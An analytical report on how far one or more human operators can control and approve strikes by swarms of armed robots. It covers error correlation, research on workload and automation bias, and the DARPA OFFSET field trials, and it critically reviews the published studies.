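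How much control people keep when they approve a task depends on the task. An order to search a valley and report any vehicles leaves the choice of targets with people, while an order to search it and destroy any vehicles makes the group a fully autonomous weapon under the US definition. One operator may well be able to direct dozens of robots on a search-and-report task. But once they find something, he either approves strikes one at a time, which makes the requests bunch up again, or approves them together and gives each one less thought.

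*Robotic Swarms* (2020), a brief from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that directly controlling each robot in a swarm would be counterproductive and "most likely, impossible", so control has to shift to the swarm as a whole. This is convincing for steering, but a person may still be able to approve each target, because the number of approvals depends on the number of targets, and 50 robots may find only two.

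*A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control* (Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which players steer simulated robots as a group. They draw on a touchscreen to mark areas that attract or repel the robots, and the software works out where each one goes. The same drawing works for six robots or 24, so fan-out no longer sets a limit. The robots are interchangeable, and the researchers observe that a player with many robots and little time can't think about them one by one. Controlling them as a group is an advantage in a game about surrounding the other side's pieces. An operator who commands armed robots this way can place them quickly, but the drawing contains no judgement about anything they find there.

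### What the coordination software decides

According to UNIDIR, after a human gives the order, a swarm's algorithms handle formation, spacing, flight paths, the distribution of tasks and, in some cases, the identification of targets. The algorithms also affect when each robot arrives, which depends on its route and its place in the queue for a task.

A central controller can give each robot in a group its job, or several leaders can each direct part of the group. Robots without a leader can vote or bid for tasks, or each can react to what its neighbours are doing. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, describes the trade-offs between these arrangements. The behaviour of a centrally run group is easier to plan in advance, but the group depends on its leader. A group without a leader copes better with losses and bad communications, but its robots decide based on what is happening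 near them, and their combined behaviour is harder to predict.

The operator of such a group may know that it will attack a convoy without knowing which robot will attack which vehicle, from what direction or in what order. Often he does not need to know, but the route matters if it crosses a village, and the order matters if the crews at the back could have surrendered after the first strike. The choice of robot matters if the one attacking the vehicle nearest to some houses has the worst view of it.

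Even a small group of robots has too many possible states for anyone to think through. If each robot is doing one of three things, such as searching, following or attacking, ten robots have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations and 20 have about 3.5 billion, without counting their positions. Verbruggen explains that checking each robot separately does not establish how the group will behave, because the group's behaviour comes from how the robots interact. Engineers typically make small changes to the algorithms and rerun the experiment, mostly in simulations or laboratories, until the group does what they want. Verbruggen does not regard the problem as insoluble, but in 2019 nobody had a reliable way to prove in advance what such a group would do.

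A group of robots needs time to respond to an order, and a second order that arrives partway through can make things worse. Verbruggen gives the example of a swarm that has partly broken up, where repeated orders to regroup can scatter it further. The operator's instinct to step in at once is therefore sometimes wrong, and researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* examined how well people can learn to time their orders, using a task in which a swarm changes from one shape to another.

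This is a serious problem for stop orders. An operator can wait for a good moment to change a group's formation, but not to stop an attack after seeing children beside the target. Verbruggen reports that some researchers think it might be difficult to abort a mission once a swarm acts dangerously. A stop order that works only when the group is in the right state would be of little use, so it has to act on each robot directly and override any coordination in progress among them. It also needs a working link to every robot.

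One way to make a group more predictable is to let the operator choose from a playbook, a set of behaviours that engineers have programmed and tested beforehand. Verbruggen expected this to be the most common method on the battlefield. She objects that a playbook reflects its designers' intentions, which may not match what the operator wants in a situation the designers never considered. She compares two American air-defence systems, the ship-based Aegis, whose commanders write their own rules for each mission, and the land-based Patriot, whose operators choose from ready-made modes on a display. A playbook limits what the group might do, but it can't ensure that the group attacks the right target. In a December 2020 test by the US military's Golden Horde programme, two weapons that used a playbook bombed the wrong target, according to Beyond the Horizon's *Drone swarms*.

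UNIDIR's *Swarm Robotics* (2020), the full report behind the brief, suggests that a launched swarm could be said to exercise tactical control over its own members. Tactical control is the military term for the detailed, local direction of movements, which an officer on the spot would normally provide. An officer can explain afterwards why he sent one vehicle round the village and another through it, but the robots' movements may have no explanation beyond a long series of small adjustments to each other.

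### One mistake made ten times

Coordination also changes how errors combine. Take ten robots that each identify one target, with a 5% chance of getting it wrong. (The figure is for illustration only.)

Suppose ten robots each have a 5% chance of misidentifying a convoy. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance of at least one mistake. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.05¹⁰, about one in 10 trillion. If all ten instead rely on a single identification, perhaps because one robot classifies the convoy and passes the result to the rest, there is a 5% chance that all ten are wrong, and otherwise none is.

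| | Independent errors | One shared identification |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one error | 40% | 5% |
| Three or more errors | About 1% | 5% |
| All ten wrong | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

The expected number of errors is the same in both cases, 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Missions go wrong an eighth as often with the shared identification, but when one does, all ten robots attack something they should have left alone. Counting only the missions that went wrong would therefore favor the shared identification, because it ignores how many wrong attacks each one involved.

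Shared errors are also harder to spot. If ten robots look at the same vehicle and their errors are independent, a single mistaken robot's answer will differ from the other nine, which warns the operator. The chance that six or more are wrong is about three in a million, so a majority vote would be very reliable. If all ten use the same software and it was never trained on this kind of ambulance, they may all make the same mistake. An operator who treats their agreement as ten separate confirmations will be too confident.

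Real groups probably fall between the two cases. Robots with identical software still see a vehicle from different angles, so some of their errors are independent. But the worst case, in which all the robots err at once, comes almost entirely from shared errors. If a common fault misleads the whole group on 2% of missions, all ten robots will err together on about 2% of missions, however accurate they are on the rest.

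A person can also be the shared source of error. If an operator mistakes a line of refugees' cars for a military column and approves the convoy as a group, every robot acts on his mistake. Approving each of ten strikes separately gives him up to ten chances to notice, but how much they help depends on whether he looks again each time. If the screen shows him the robot group's own label and he has 5 seconds, he may accept the label, an example of the automation bias that researchers have measured in laboratory experiments. His ten approvals then add very little to the one identification they all depend on.

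### Several operators, one group

When requests bunch together, a second operator allows more time for each one, as long as someone has divided the requests between the two people. Twelve approvals in a minute then leave 10 seconds for each rather than 5. Without a clear division, both operators may open the same request while another runs out of time, or each may assume that the other has checked a request. A second opinion on the same target reduces errors if the two people judge independently. If both look at the same picture with the same label, they can easily make the same mistake.

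Two people who command the same robots can also give conflicting orders. One might tell the group to hold while the other approves an attack, so the software needs a rule for which order to follow. It could be the latest order or the senior person's. Always obeying a stop order from either person seems safest for people near the target, but it lets one mistaken operator halt an attack that others urgently need.

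Conflicts can arise even when nobody gives a contradictory order. If one operator pulls a robot away from a vehicle because he has doubts about the vehicle, the swarm may reassign it to a robot under a second operator who doesn't know about those doubts. To prevent this, the system has to distinguish between withdrawing a robot and withdrawing a target.

Handovers at the end of a shift, or between a unit that launches the robots and another that directs the attack, are risky. The new operator takes over designations, perhaps without knowing why his predecessor chose them. He also needs time to work out what each robot is doing. Crandall and colleagues allow for this with a switching interval, during which a robot's performance may keep falling. If the interval lasts 20 seconds for each of ten robots, he needs more than three minutes to understand them all. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed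 Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, note that people can also take a long time to regain their grasp of a task after an interruption. A handover during a busy period is therefore likely to go badly.

It can be hard to establish who was responsible for a strike. UNIDIR points out that many people shape a military attack before anyone fires, because analysts, planners and commanders each limit the choices of those who come after them. In a coordinated group of robots, software also redistributes the work during the attack. One person may have designated a convoy as the target, another may have approved the attack, and a third may have taken over the robots a minute before impact, while the software sent a different robot from the one he was watching. Each of them can truthfully say that another person or the software made the decisive choice.

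Verbruggen expects armed forces would still hold the operators accountable, but she doubts whether this is fair to people who are struggling to control the weapon. She mentions recording every decision as one possible safeguard. Such records would help investigators reconstruct who gave which order. Investigators would find it much harder to determine who should have noticed that an order no longer made sense, unless one named person was responsible for each target from designation to impact and had enough time to watch it.

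## Laboratory experiments on workload and trust in machine advice

An operator with ten strikes to approve may be too busy to look at each target properly, or he may look and accept the software's label anyway. Researchers study overload by giving people more robots to watch and seeing how they cope. They study misplaced trust by giving people machine advice that is often wrong and counting how many follow it. The participants are mostly students and members of the public, with some military cadets.

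### Watching more robots

*From One to Many* (Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 18 people aged 18 to 29 each sat beside a small arena that held 15 wheeled robots. In each trial, between one and 15 of the robots drove at random for one, three or five minutes while the rest stood still. The participant had to keep the moving robots inside the arena with a single button that made them all turn at once. Each participant completed all 24 combinations of duration and number of moving robots, and rated the difficulty of each.

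The more robots were moving, the harder people found the task. Converted from the published test statistics, the effect size is about 0.49 for the number of robots, which is large, and about 0.05 for the duration. (The measure is partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after setting the other factors aside.)

Difficulty probably kept rising as the number of robots grew, in steps too small to show up with only 18 people. They did not rate 11 robots as significantly harder than 9, or 15 as significantly harder than 13, but they did rate 13 as harder than 9, and 15 as harder than 11. The ratings were flattest between three and seven robots, where no two group sizes differed significantly.

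The button acted on every moving robot, so people with a bigger group had no more controls to operate, but they had more to watch and it was harder to choose when to press.

Kaduk and colleagues write that the number of robots had the strongest effect in the longest trials, but their test found no significant interaction between number and duration. Five-minute trials are also a poor guide to a shift of several hours. Participants tended to overestimate the length of the one-minute trials and underestimate that of the five-minute trials. An operator who relies on his sense of how long ago he last checked a robot could therefore wait too long to check it again.

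The number of robots can also change during a mission, as some crash and others arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect workload with 34 adults in the UK and the US, recruited online. Each participant watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. In every clip one drone vanished, and the participant named its colour and then rated the workload from 1 to 7. For 16 of the participants the number of drones changed by no more than two from one clip to the next, and for the other 18 it could change by as many as 16.

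When the number of drones rose by two or four from one clip to the next, participants generally rated the workload as equal to or lower than when the previous clip had shown the same number. When it fell by two, they rated the workload as equal or higher. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as some of the strain from the larger group carrying over, and several participants did describe a lingering effort. Another possible explanation is that people tend to repeat the rating they have just given.

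After jumps of eight or more, these differences in the ratings disappeared and accuracy changed instead. People named the colour correctly less often after an increase and more often after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that larger jumps would push the workload ratings further from the baseline. The ratings moved closer to it, but the researchers count the prediction as supported because they think a large jump shocks people into a mental reset. This explanation differs from the original prediction, and the experiment did not test it separately.

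They give no significance tests or effect sizes, so some of these patterns could be chance. The fall in accuracy matters most for armed robots. If it is real, an operator who is suddenly given eight more robots is most likely to miss something just after they arrive, when he also knows least about their targets.

### What the screen shows

Workload also depends on the display. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) describes an online game in which volunteers steered a swarm of very simple robots to push objects around. Some players saw every robot. Others saw only an outline around the swarm, a dot at its average position, or a dot with an ellipse showing how far the swarm had spread. Players with the dot and ellipse finished fastest, followed by those with only the dot, those who saw every robot, and those with the outline. The researchers had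 expected players to do worse the less they could see.

Early testers had said that following 100 robots was overwhelming, which may explain the result. However, the researchers recorded completion times rather than workload, and only for finished games, so the data exclude games that players abandoned in frustration. All the robots also obeyed the same command, and none of them mattered individually.

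An operator who saw an armed group only as a dot and an ellipse would know where the group was, but not that one drone had started following a bus. Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need to look at individual robots, for example to diagnose a fault. A summary display makes a group easier to steer partly because it hides details the operator would need to see before approving a strike.

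No participant in these three studies had to approve an attack. Participants in Cummings and Mitchell's strike simulation did, but that experiment was too small to show how workload grows. Together, the results suggest that effort keeps rising as robots are added, at least up to 15, when a person has to follow each one. Effort may rise much less when the person can treat the group as one object, but an operator who has to judge each target cannot do so.

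### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to take it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites Mary Cummings's 2004 paper on automation bias in time-critical decision aids among earlier studies that were often limited to aviation or to narrow samples. Horowitz also directed the Pentagon office behind Directive 3000.09.

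One experiment tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

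People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

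The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than the paper's title suggests, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Its upper end also rests on few people, since only 25 participants correctly answered both questions testing knowledge of AI. A separate analysis measured whether the changes were improvements. Among people who had done badly during practice, the rate of accurate use of the AI's advice rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

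The participants also did little better than chance at the task. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how untrained people respond to advice, but a poor guide to how a soldier who knows what an enemy vehicle looks like would respond.

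### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point repeated the experiment with future army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 West Point cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey aged 25 or under who had been to university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could find the right answer by checking the picture against a guide.

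When the AI's advice in this task was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 18.2% for the public (95% confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3%) and 8.3% for the cadets (4.4 to 12.1%). These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

It is much less clear why the cadets differed from the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may be responsible, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets got 77% of their five practice rounds right and the public 52%. The analysis adjusts for this, but five rounds are only a rough measure of skill. The cadets also chose a military career, took the test three years later than the public, and earned a small amount of course credit for it. An experiment that randomly assigned cadets to receive the training or not would give far better evidence of whether it works.

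Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases, and conclude that whatever protects the cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. This figure seems flawed, because the analysis is supposed to cover only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, yet its 1,592 cases roughly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. That total is around 1,580, since 702 people each did five easier rounds and about 45% of those rounds included advice. The analysis therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the person sensibly kept it.

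If so, the 45% greatly overstates how often people rejected good advice. The figures for wrong advice would also include rounds without disagreement, so they would understate how often people gave in when the AI contradicted them.

### Reversing a decision to kill

People gave in to a machine's advice far more often in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 rounds, participants playing the operator of an armed drone saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Each photograph carried a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then either fired a missile or withdrew.

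The robot said that it could make mistakes and that the decision belonged to the participant. It did not process the pictures, and simply disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds.

| | 135 undergraduates, in person | 423 US adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
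| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Went against their first answer in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the online experiment, people were less accurate than chance after the robot disagreed with them. Their initial answers were usually right, so a robot that contradicted them at random was usually wrong.

In both experiments, people's odds of changing their answer were about 1.6 times as high when they had first answered "enemy" as when they had first answered "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold fire. Many participants still changed "civilian" to "enemy" on a robot's advice.

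Whether this counts as overtrust depends on what the participants could have known, and they never found out whether an answer was right. Someone who believes he is right 70% of the time and the robot 85% should expect the robot to be right in about 71% of their disagreements. Holbrook and colleagues object that people might have noticed something was wrong with a robot that disagreed with them half the time. But a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical undergraduate about four times in 12, and few people would notice the difference between that and the six disagreements here. The participants may have reasoned soundly from what they believed about the robot, though nobody had given them any grounds for that belief.

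The results may be so much worse than West Point's because people resist bad advice when they can see the evidence for themselves. In the easier aircraft rounds, the picture contained the answer and people could compare it with a guide. In the drone task, the symbol had disappeared, so they had only an uncertain memory to weigh against the machine's firm advice. No experiment here directly varied whether people could see the evidence, and the tasks and participants also differed in other ways. If this explanation is right, an operator who gets the software's label without a clear picture is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets.

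### Advice from a familiar robot

Participants in the drone task had not worked with the robot before, whereas soldiers may work with the same system for months. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) paired 62 US military cadets with an adviser for a three-month course that included command exercises. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. At the end, each cadet chose among five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war.

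The adviser first recommended sacrificing the civilians, which in this scenario meant the fewest deaths overall. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. The adviser then recommended protecting the civilians, although more soldiers would die, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. Both shifts were large, with effect sizes (*r*) of 0.58 and 0.65.

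All the cadets got the two recommendations in the same order, and no group went without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because someone asked them again. The question was also about values, so the answers don't measure how well cadets identify a target. Still, the cadets were in military training and knew their adviser well, and about half changed their answers to a question about mass killing after a short written recommendation.

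Whether the adviser was a machine made no detectable difference. The West Point cadets did not distinguish significantly between the AI and the human analyst either. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to follow advice, and operators might accept a wrong label from an intelligence officer just as easily. Software, however, can repeat one wrong label to every operator who uses it.

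### What reduces the errors

Having the operator judge the target before seeing the machine's answer is evidently not enough to prevent overreliance. The aircraft and drone tasks both worked this way, and most of Holbrook's participants still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. Judging first may still help, but neither experiment included people who saw the advice first, for comparison. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people think harder reduced their overreliance on AI. They suggest a compulsory pause before the advice appears, or advice only on request, but did not test either with decisions to kill.

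A busy operator may not have time for such a pause. With 12 vehicles to approve, ten-second pauses alone would take two minutes, and his information about each scene would become more outdated.

More time does not guarantee better judgement. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked and still followed a robot that disagreed at random. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds (about 3.5 percentage points more when the advice came from an AI). Those rounds allowed 7 seconds instead of 10 but also hid more of the aircraft, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change was due to time.

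People who are good at the task seem less likely to be swayed by AI advice. In the nine-country experiment, those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. This supports training operators to recognise targets without the software, as well as to use it. Such training takes time beforehand but should take little during an attack. However, the evidence is a correlation, and in the comparison with West Point, practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

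Another approach is to tell the operator how far to trust the system. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the young people in the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cadets have learned to match their trust to a system's reliability. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Relying on such descriptions would be useful if they were accurate, but dangerous if a manufacturer exaggerated. A label of this kind adds almost no delay, but it describes the system in general and does not warn the operator when the software is unsure about a particular vehicle.

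Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to check the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Making the machine less like a person seems to make little difference. Holbrook's online participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking, gesturing humanoid and in 65.1% of those with a plain device that displayed its answer as text.

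Better software would reduce the number of wrong recommendations, but people may then check less. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues also cite, found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. That does not mean that worse software would be safer. Suppose one system is wrong 20% of the time and its operator misses 30% of the mistakes, while another is wrong 2% of the time and its operator misses 80%. Wrong approvals make up 6% of decisions with the first system and 1.6% with the second. The better system causes fewer wrong attacks, even though its operator has become a much weaker safeguard. (All the percentages in this example are invented.)

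### Simulations without real stakes

Participants in all of these experiments knew that nobody would die. Holbrook and colleagues showed people pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The participants said they took the task seriously, but their performance had no consequences for anyone. *The Development of Overtrust* acknowledges the same weakness in an experiment where trusting a robot put a fictional cat at risk, and raises the question of whether people would have made the same choice with their own pet.

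Real stakes could make people rely on the machine more or less. An operator who may kill a child might check its advice more carefully. He might also rely on it more because he is frightened and tired, and Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stress makes people more inclined to trust it. Hesitation can also be dangerous in combat. If he rejects a correct warning, soldiers on his own side may die, and he may have to explain why he overruled the software, whereas none of the participants had a commander waiting for an answer.

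The experiments also contain far more bad advice than an army would knowingly accept. About half of the recommendations in the aircraft task were wrong, as were well over half of the robot's disagreements in the drone task. If a system in service is wrong once in 100 recommendations, an operator who makes 12 decisions has an 89% chance of receiving no wrong advice. The main concern is then whether the operator still checks the advice after weeks in which it has almost always been right, and a 12-minute survey cannot measure that.

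Participants in the aircraft and drone tasks always had to give an answer, much like an operator in the loop who must approve each attack. An operator on the loop can make a fatal mistake by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues say their experiment could not measure that kind of error, in which a person fails to act because the machine has given no warning. To measure it, researchers would have to put people in front of a system that is about to attack the wrong target, give them no warning, and count how many stop it.

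## Field trials of one operator commanding many robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the best-documented field trials from 2018 to 2021 in a programme called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics, or OFFSET. The trials tested whether one person could send a large number of robots into a town and keep them searching it, which is a more basic question than whether a person would stop a wrong attack.

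Two teams built complete systems for OFFSET. Raytheon BBN led one team, which included Oregon State University and the company SIFT, and Northrop Grumman built the other system. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the Northrop Grumman system and lists five outdoor field experiments. The first four took place at Camp Roberts in California (October 2018), Fort Benning in Georgia (June 2019), Camp Shelby in Mississippi (December 2019) and Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state (June 2020). The next planned experiment was cancelled because of the pandemic. The fifth took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell in Tennessee, in a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings.

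The robots were small, cheap drones and wheeled vehicles. Their mission at Fort Campbell was to search the town, get past its defenders and secure "high value targets". Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood for the defenders, civilians, bombs and targets. The robots carried short-range radio transmitters in place of weapons, and some of the tags had transmitters that could disable a robot.

### One commander and 100 robots

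In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude from the Raytheon-led team's work at Fort Campbell that one person can supervise such a swarm. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* is more emphatic, answering "Absolutely".

The commander wore a virtual reality headset in a room with no view of the robots, and saw a three-dimensional model of the town with an icon for each robot. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand, and the commander released it in stages. The commander could then add orders, such as surveying a particular building. Software usually chose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route.

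Two people took turns as commander. Both had worked on the project for four years and had helped develop the system, so the study shows what experts could do but not how a newly trained soldier would cope.

The "100 robots" also include simulated ones, which are easier to command because they don't break down or block each other's way. In the shifts that produced workload data, neither commander deployed 100 physical robots alone. The most that a lone commander had available for a full mission was 93. On the day DARPA brought visitors there were 91, and the commander's total reached 103 different robots over two hours, counting simulated ones. The team planned to use 118 the next day, but after network failures it launched a mission with 81. On the last day it deployed 140, with both commanders working at once.

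Taranta and colleagues report that one Northrop Grumman operator with a laptop and a mouse commanded 174 physical robots at the same time, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. In one example, the operator started a whole mission with nine orders and 14 marks on a map. In one run, 100 robots detected about 600 tagged objects in the first 20 minutes.

That is good evidence that one trained person can spread a large group of robots over a small town and have them search it. Taranta and colleagues also claim that the operator stayed sufficiently aware of the situation, but they report no measurement of this. They say a user study should follow once new robot software is ready.

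### The workload results

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100 every five seconds, using software that combined sensor readings of heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. They counted a score of 60 or more as overload.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divides by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. IEEE Spectrum reported that the controllers were overloaded only 3 percent of the time.

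This figure is much less reliable than it looks. The commander's job was largely visual, but the headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in the visual part of the score with an average from a model of someone supervising a single large drone. That average stayed the same even when the commander's display got crowded. The noise meter also malfunctioned on every shift, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values around the average of the good ones. Stress probably caused an error in the other direction by raising the commanders' heart and breathing rates, which made their physical workload look higher than it was.

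The estimates also disagree with the commanders' own ratings. The highest average estimate came from an hour-long shift with only 26 simulated robots, held in a hotel conference room because of rain. That shift also had the highest share of estimates showing overload (72 of 761, or 9.5%). Yet it was the easiest of the 12 shifts by the commanders' ratings. Across the 12 shifts, the published averages of the two measures are practically unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1. Two commanders and 12 shifts are too few to tell which measure is wrong.

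Neither measure counts mistakes. A commander can feel calm, and have a normal heart rate, while a robot is following the wrong person.

Overload was also more common early in the shift on the visitors' day, which the average does not show. For the first 35 minutes, the commander had to launch everything at once and keep as many robots as possible moving. In that period 70 of 432 estimates (16%) were in the overload range, compared with 57 of 1,216 (5%) in the rest of the shift. If the robots in a real attack requested approvals during such a rush, the commander would already be struggling.

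Both commanders said that picking out individual robots by hand was hard work. One reported feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose. In a session that mixed physical and simulated drones, this commander had to launch only the simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew nearby. This was probably the part of the trial closest to approving strikes one by one, because the commander had to make a series of separate choices, any of which could hurt someone. It was also one of the two situations that this commander described as overload.

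### What failed

The other situation was a failing network. The Raytheon-led team's robots communicated through a mobile phone network and needed a clear line to its base station, so they lost contact regularly, and always inside buildings. At one point the positions on the commander's display were at least half a minute old. The team kept sending orders anyway, and the commander later said, "We were flying blind." At 5 metres per second, a modest speed chosen for illustration, a drone would travel 150 metres in half a minute, half the width of the mock town.

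A failure on 17 November shows how missing position data can delay a stop order. The commander launched a mission at 13:31 in strong winds, but no position data came through. Drones of an older model began to crash almost immediately, most likely because of the wind. Colleagues asked the commander to recall the rest, which was impossible until the data returned about four minutes later. The recall orders started at 13:37, six minutes after launch. These drones were unarmed and over a training ground, but an armed drone sent to the wrong target would have struck long before the recall.

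The longest unbroken overload in the study, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, happened earlier in the same shift, while the team was restarting failed software and switching to 30 simulated robots. The commander was not directing a very large group at the time. The formulas for fan-out assume that interruptions come from the robots, but here the control system took up much of the commander's attention.

Robots also got in each other's way. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) looks for better ways to launch large groups from a small area, using the same system, designed for one operator and up to 250 vehicles. When dozens of robots took off together, many were blocked and waited for a clear path. Most could eventually resolve this themselves, but on the visitors' day the commander intervened early to get them moving, which added to the overload.

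Northrop Grumman's team had built a different network, in which robots could pass messages to each other without a central station. The team's main problem was navigation. Its ground robots could not locate themselves precisely enough to drive through a doorway, so the team mostly took part in the first of the mission's four phases, deployment and reconnaissance. The record of 174 robots per operator therefore comes mainly from searching rather than from the later phases, which included a raid and most resembled an attack.

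### The people around the operator

Northrop Grumman's operator did not work alone. Taranta and colleagues describe five roles:

- The swarm commander sets the objectives, makes the plan and changes it as the mission goes on, but does not control the robots.
- The swarm operator turns the plan into orders for the robots and reports what they find.
- The health engineer watches the network and fixes faults remotely.
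- The field operations officer runs launches, recoveries and safety on the ground.
- Field support staff carry, repair and relaunch the robots.

At Fort Campbell, the first four roles had one person each, the fifth had eight or nine, and an engineer from the network's manufacturer helped. That makes 13 or 14 people for 174 robots, or about 12 or 13 robots per person.

This is still far fewer people per robot than the three to six per small drone that CSIS counted in Ukraine, although those crews were carrying out strikes in a war. Short battery life and the experiment's safety rules accounted for some of the support staff, and Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer as the technology matures.

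The team arrived at its five roles through experience, and each role carried as much responsibility as one person could handle. The commander decided what the group of robots should do, and the operator made it happen. Better batteries would not remove this split. If the robots were armed, someone would have to decide whether the commander or the operator judges each target. The commander knows more about the purpose of the mission, while the operator has a better idea of what the robots are doing.

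The Raytheon-led team divided the work similarly. A colleague told the commander which plans and orders to issue, and others ran the software, changed batteries and watched for danger. Messages for the commander went through the researcher running the workload study. Both commanders said talking to the team added to their workload, since they had to stop what they were doing in the headset, work out what someone wanted and find their place again.

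On the last day, the Raytheon-led team had only the southern half of the town, because Northrop Grumman's team was using the rest. The Raytheon-led team's two commanders divided their half into west and east. The western commander found this easier than working alone. The eastern commander found it harder, because of the extra talk and because it was not always clear whose order had caused something near the boundary. Only the western commander wore sensors, and the readings stayed in the normal range. Adding a second operator may therefore reduce one person's workload partly by increasing the other's.

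### The trials of 2026

The US military now wants ordinary troops to have this kind of control. On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a competition with up to $100 million in awards. It ran the competition with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for autonomous weapons. Companies must produce software that turns a commander's spoken or written instructions into orders for a mixed group of air, land and sea vehicles, and those that fail a round are eliminated.

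The guidance for companies deals with one of the problems seen at Fort Campbell. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the software must work over intermittent links and give operators a realistic picture of what they can still reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator who knows the picture is 30 seconds old can at least hold back an order that depends on it.

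Orders in plain language can be ambiguous. One sample command in the guidance is to hold position and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A person or the software has to decide what counts as a threat, and the order does not specify what the vehicles should do about it. Breaking Defense also describes the aim as software that can adapt a plan without asking the human for new instructions. Fewer questions mean a lighter workload for the operator, but in an armed group some of those questions would be about whether to attack.

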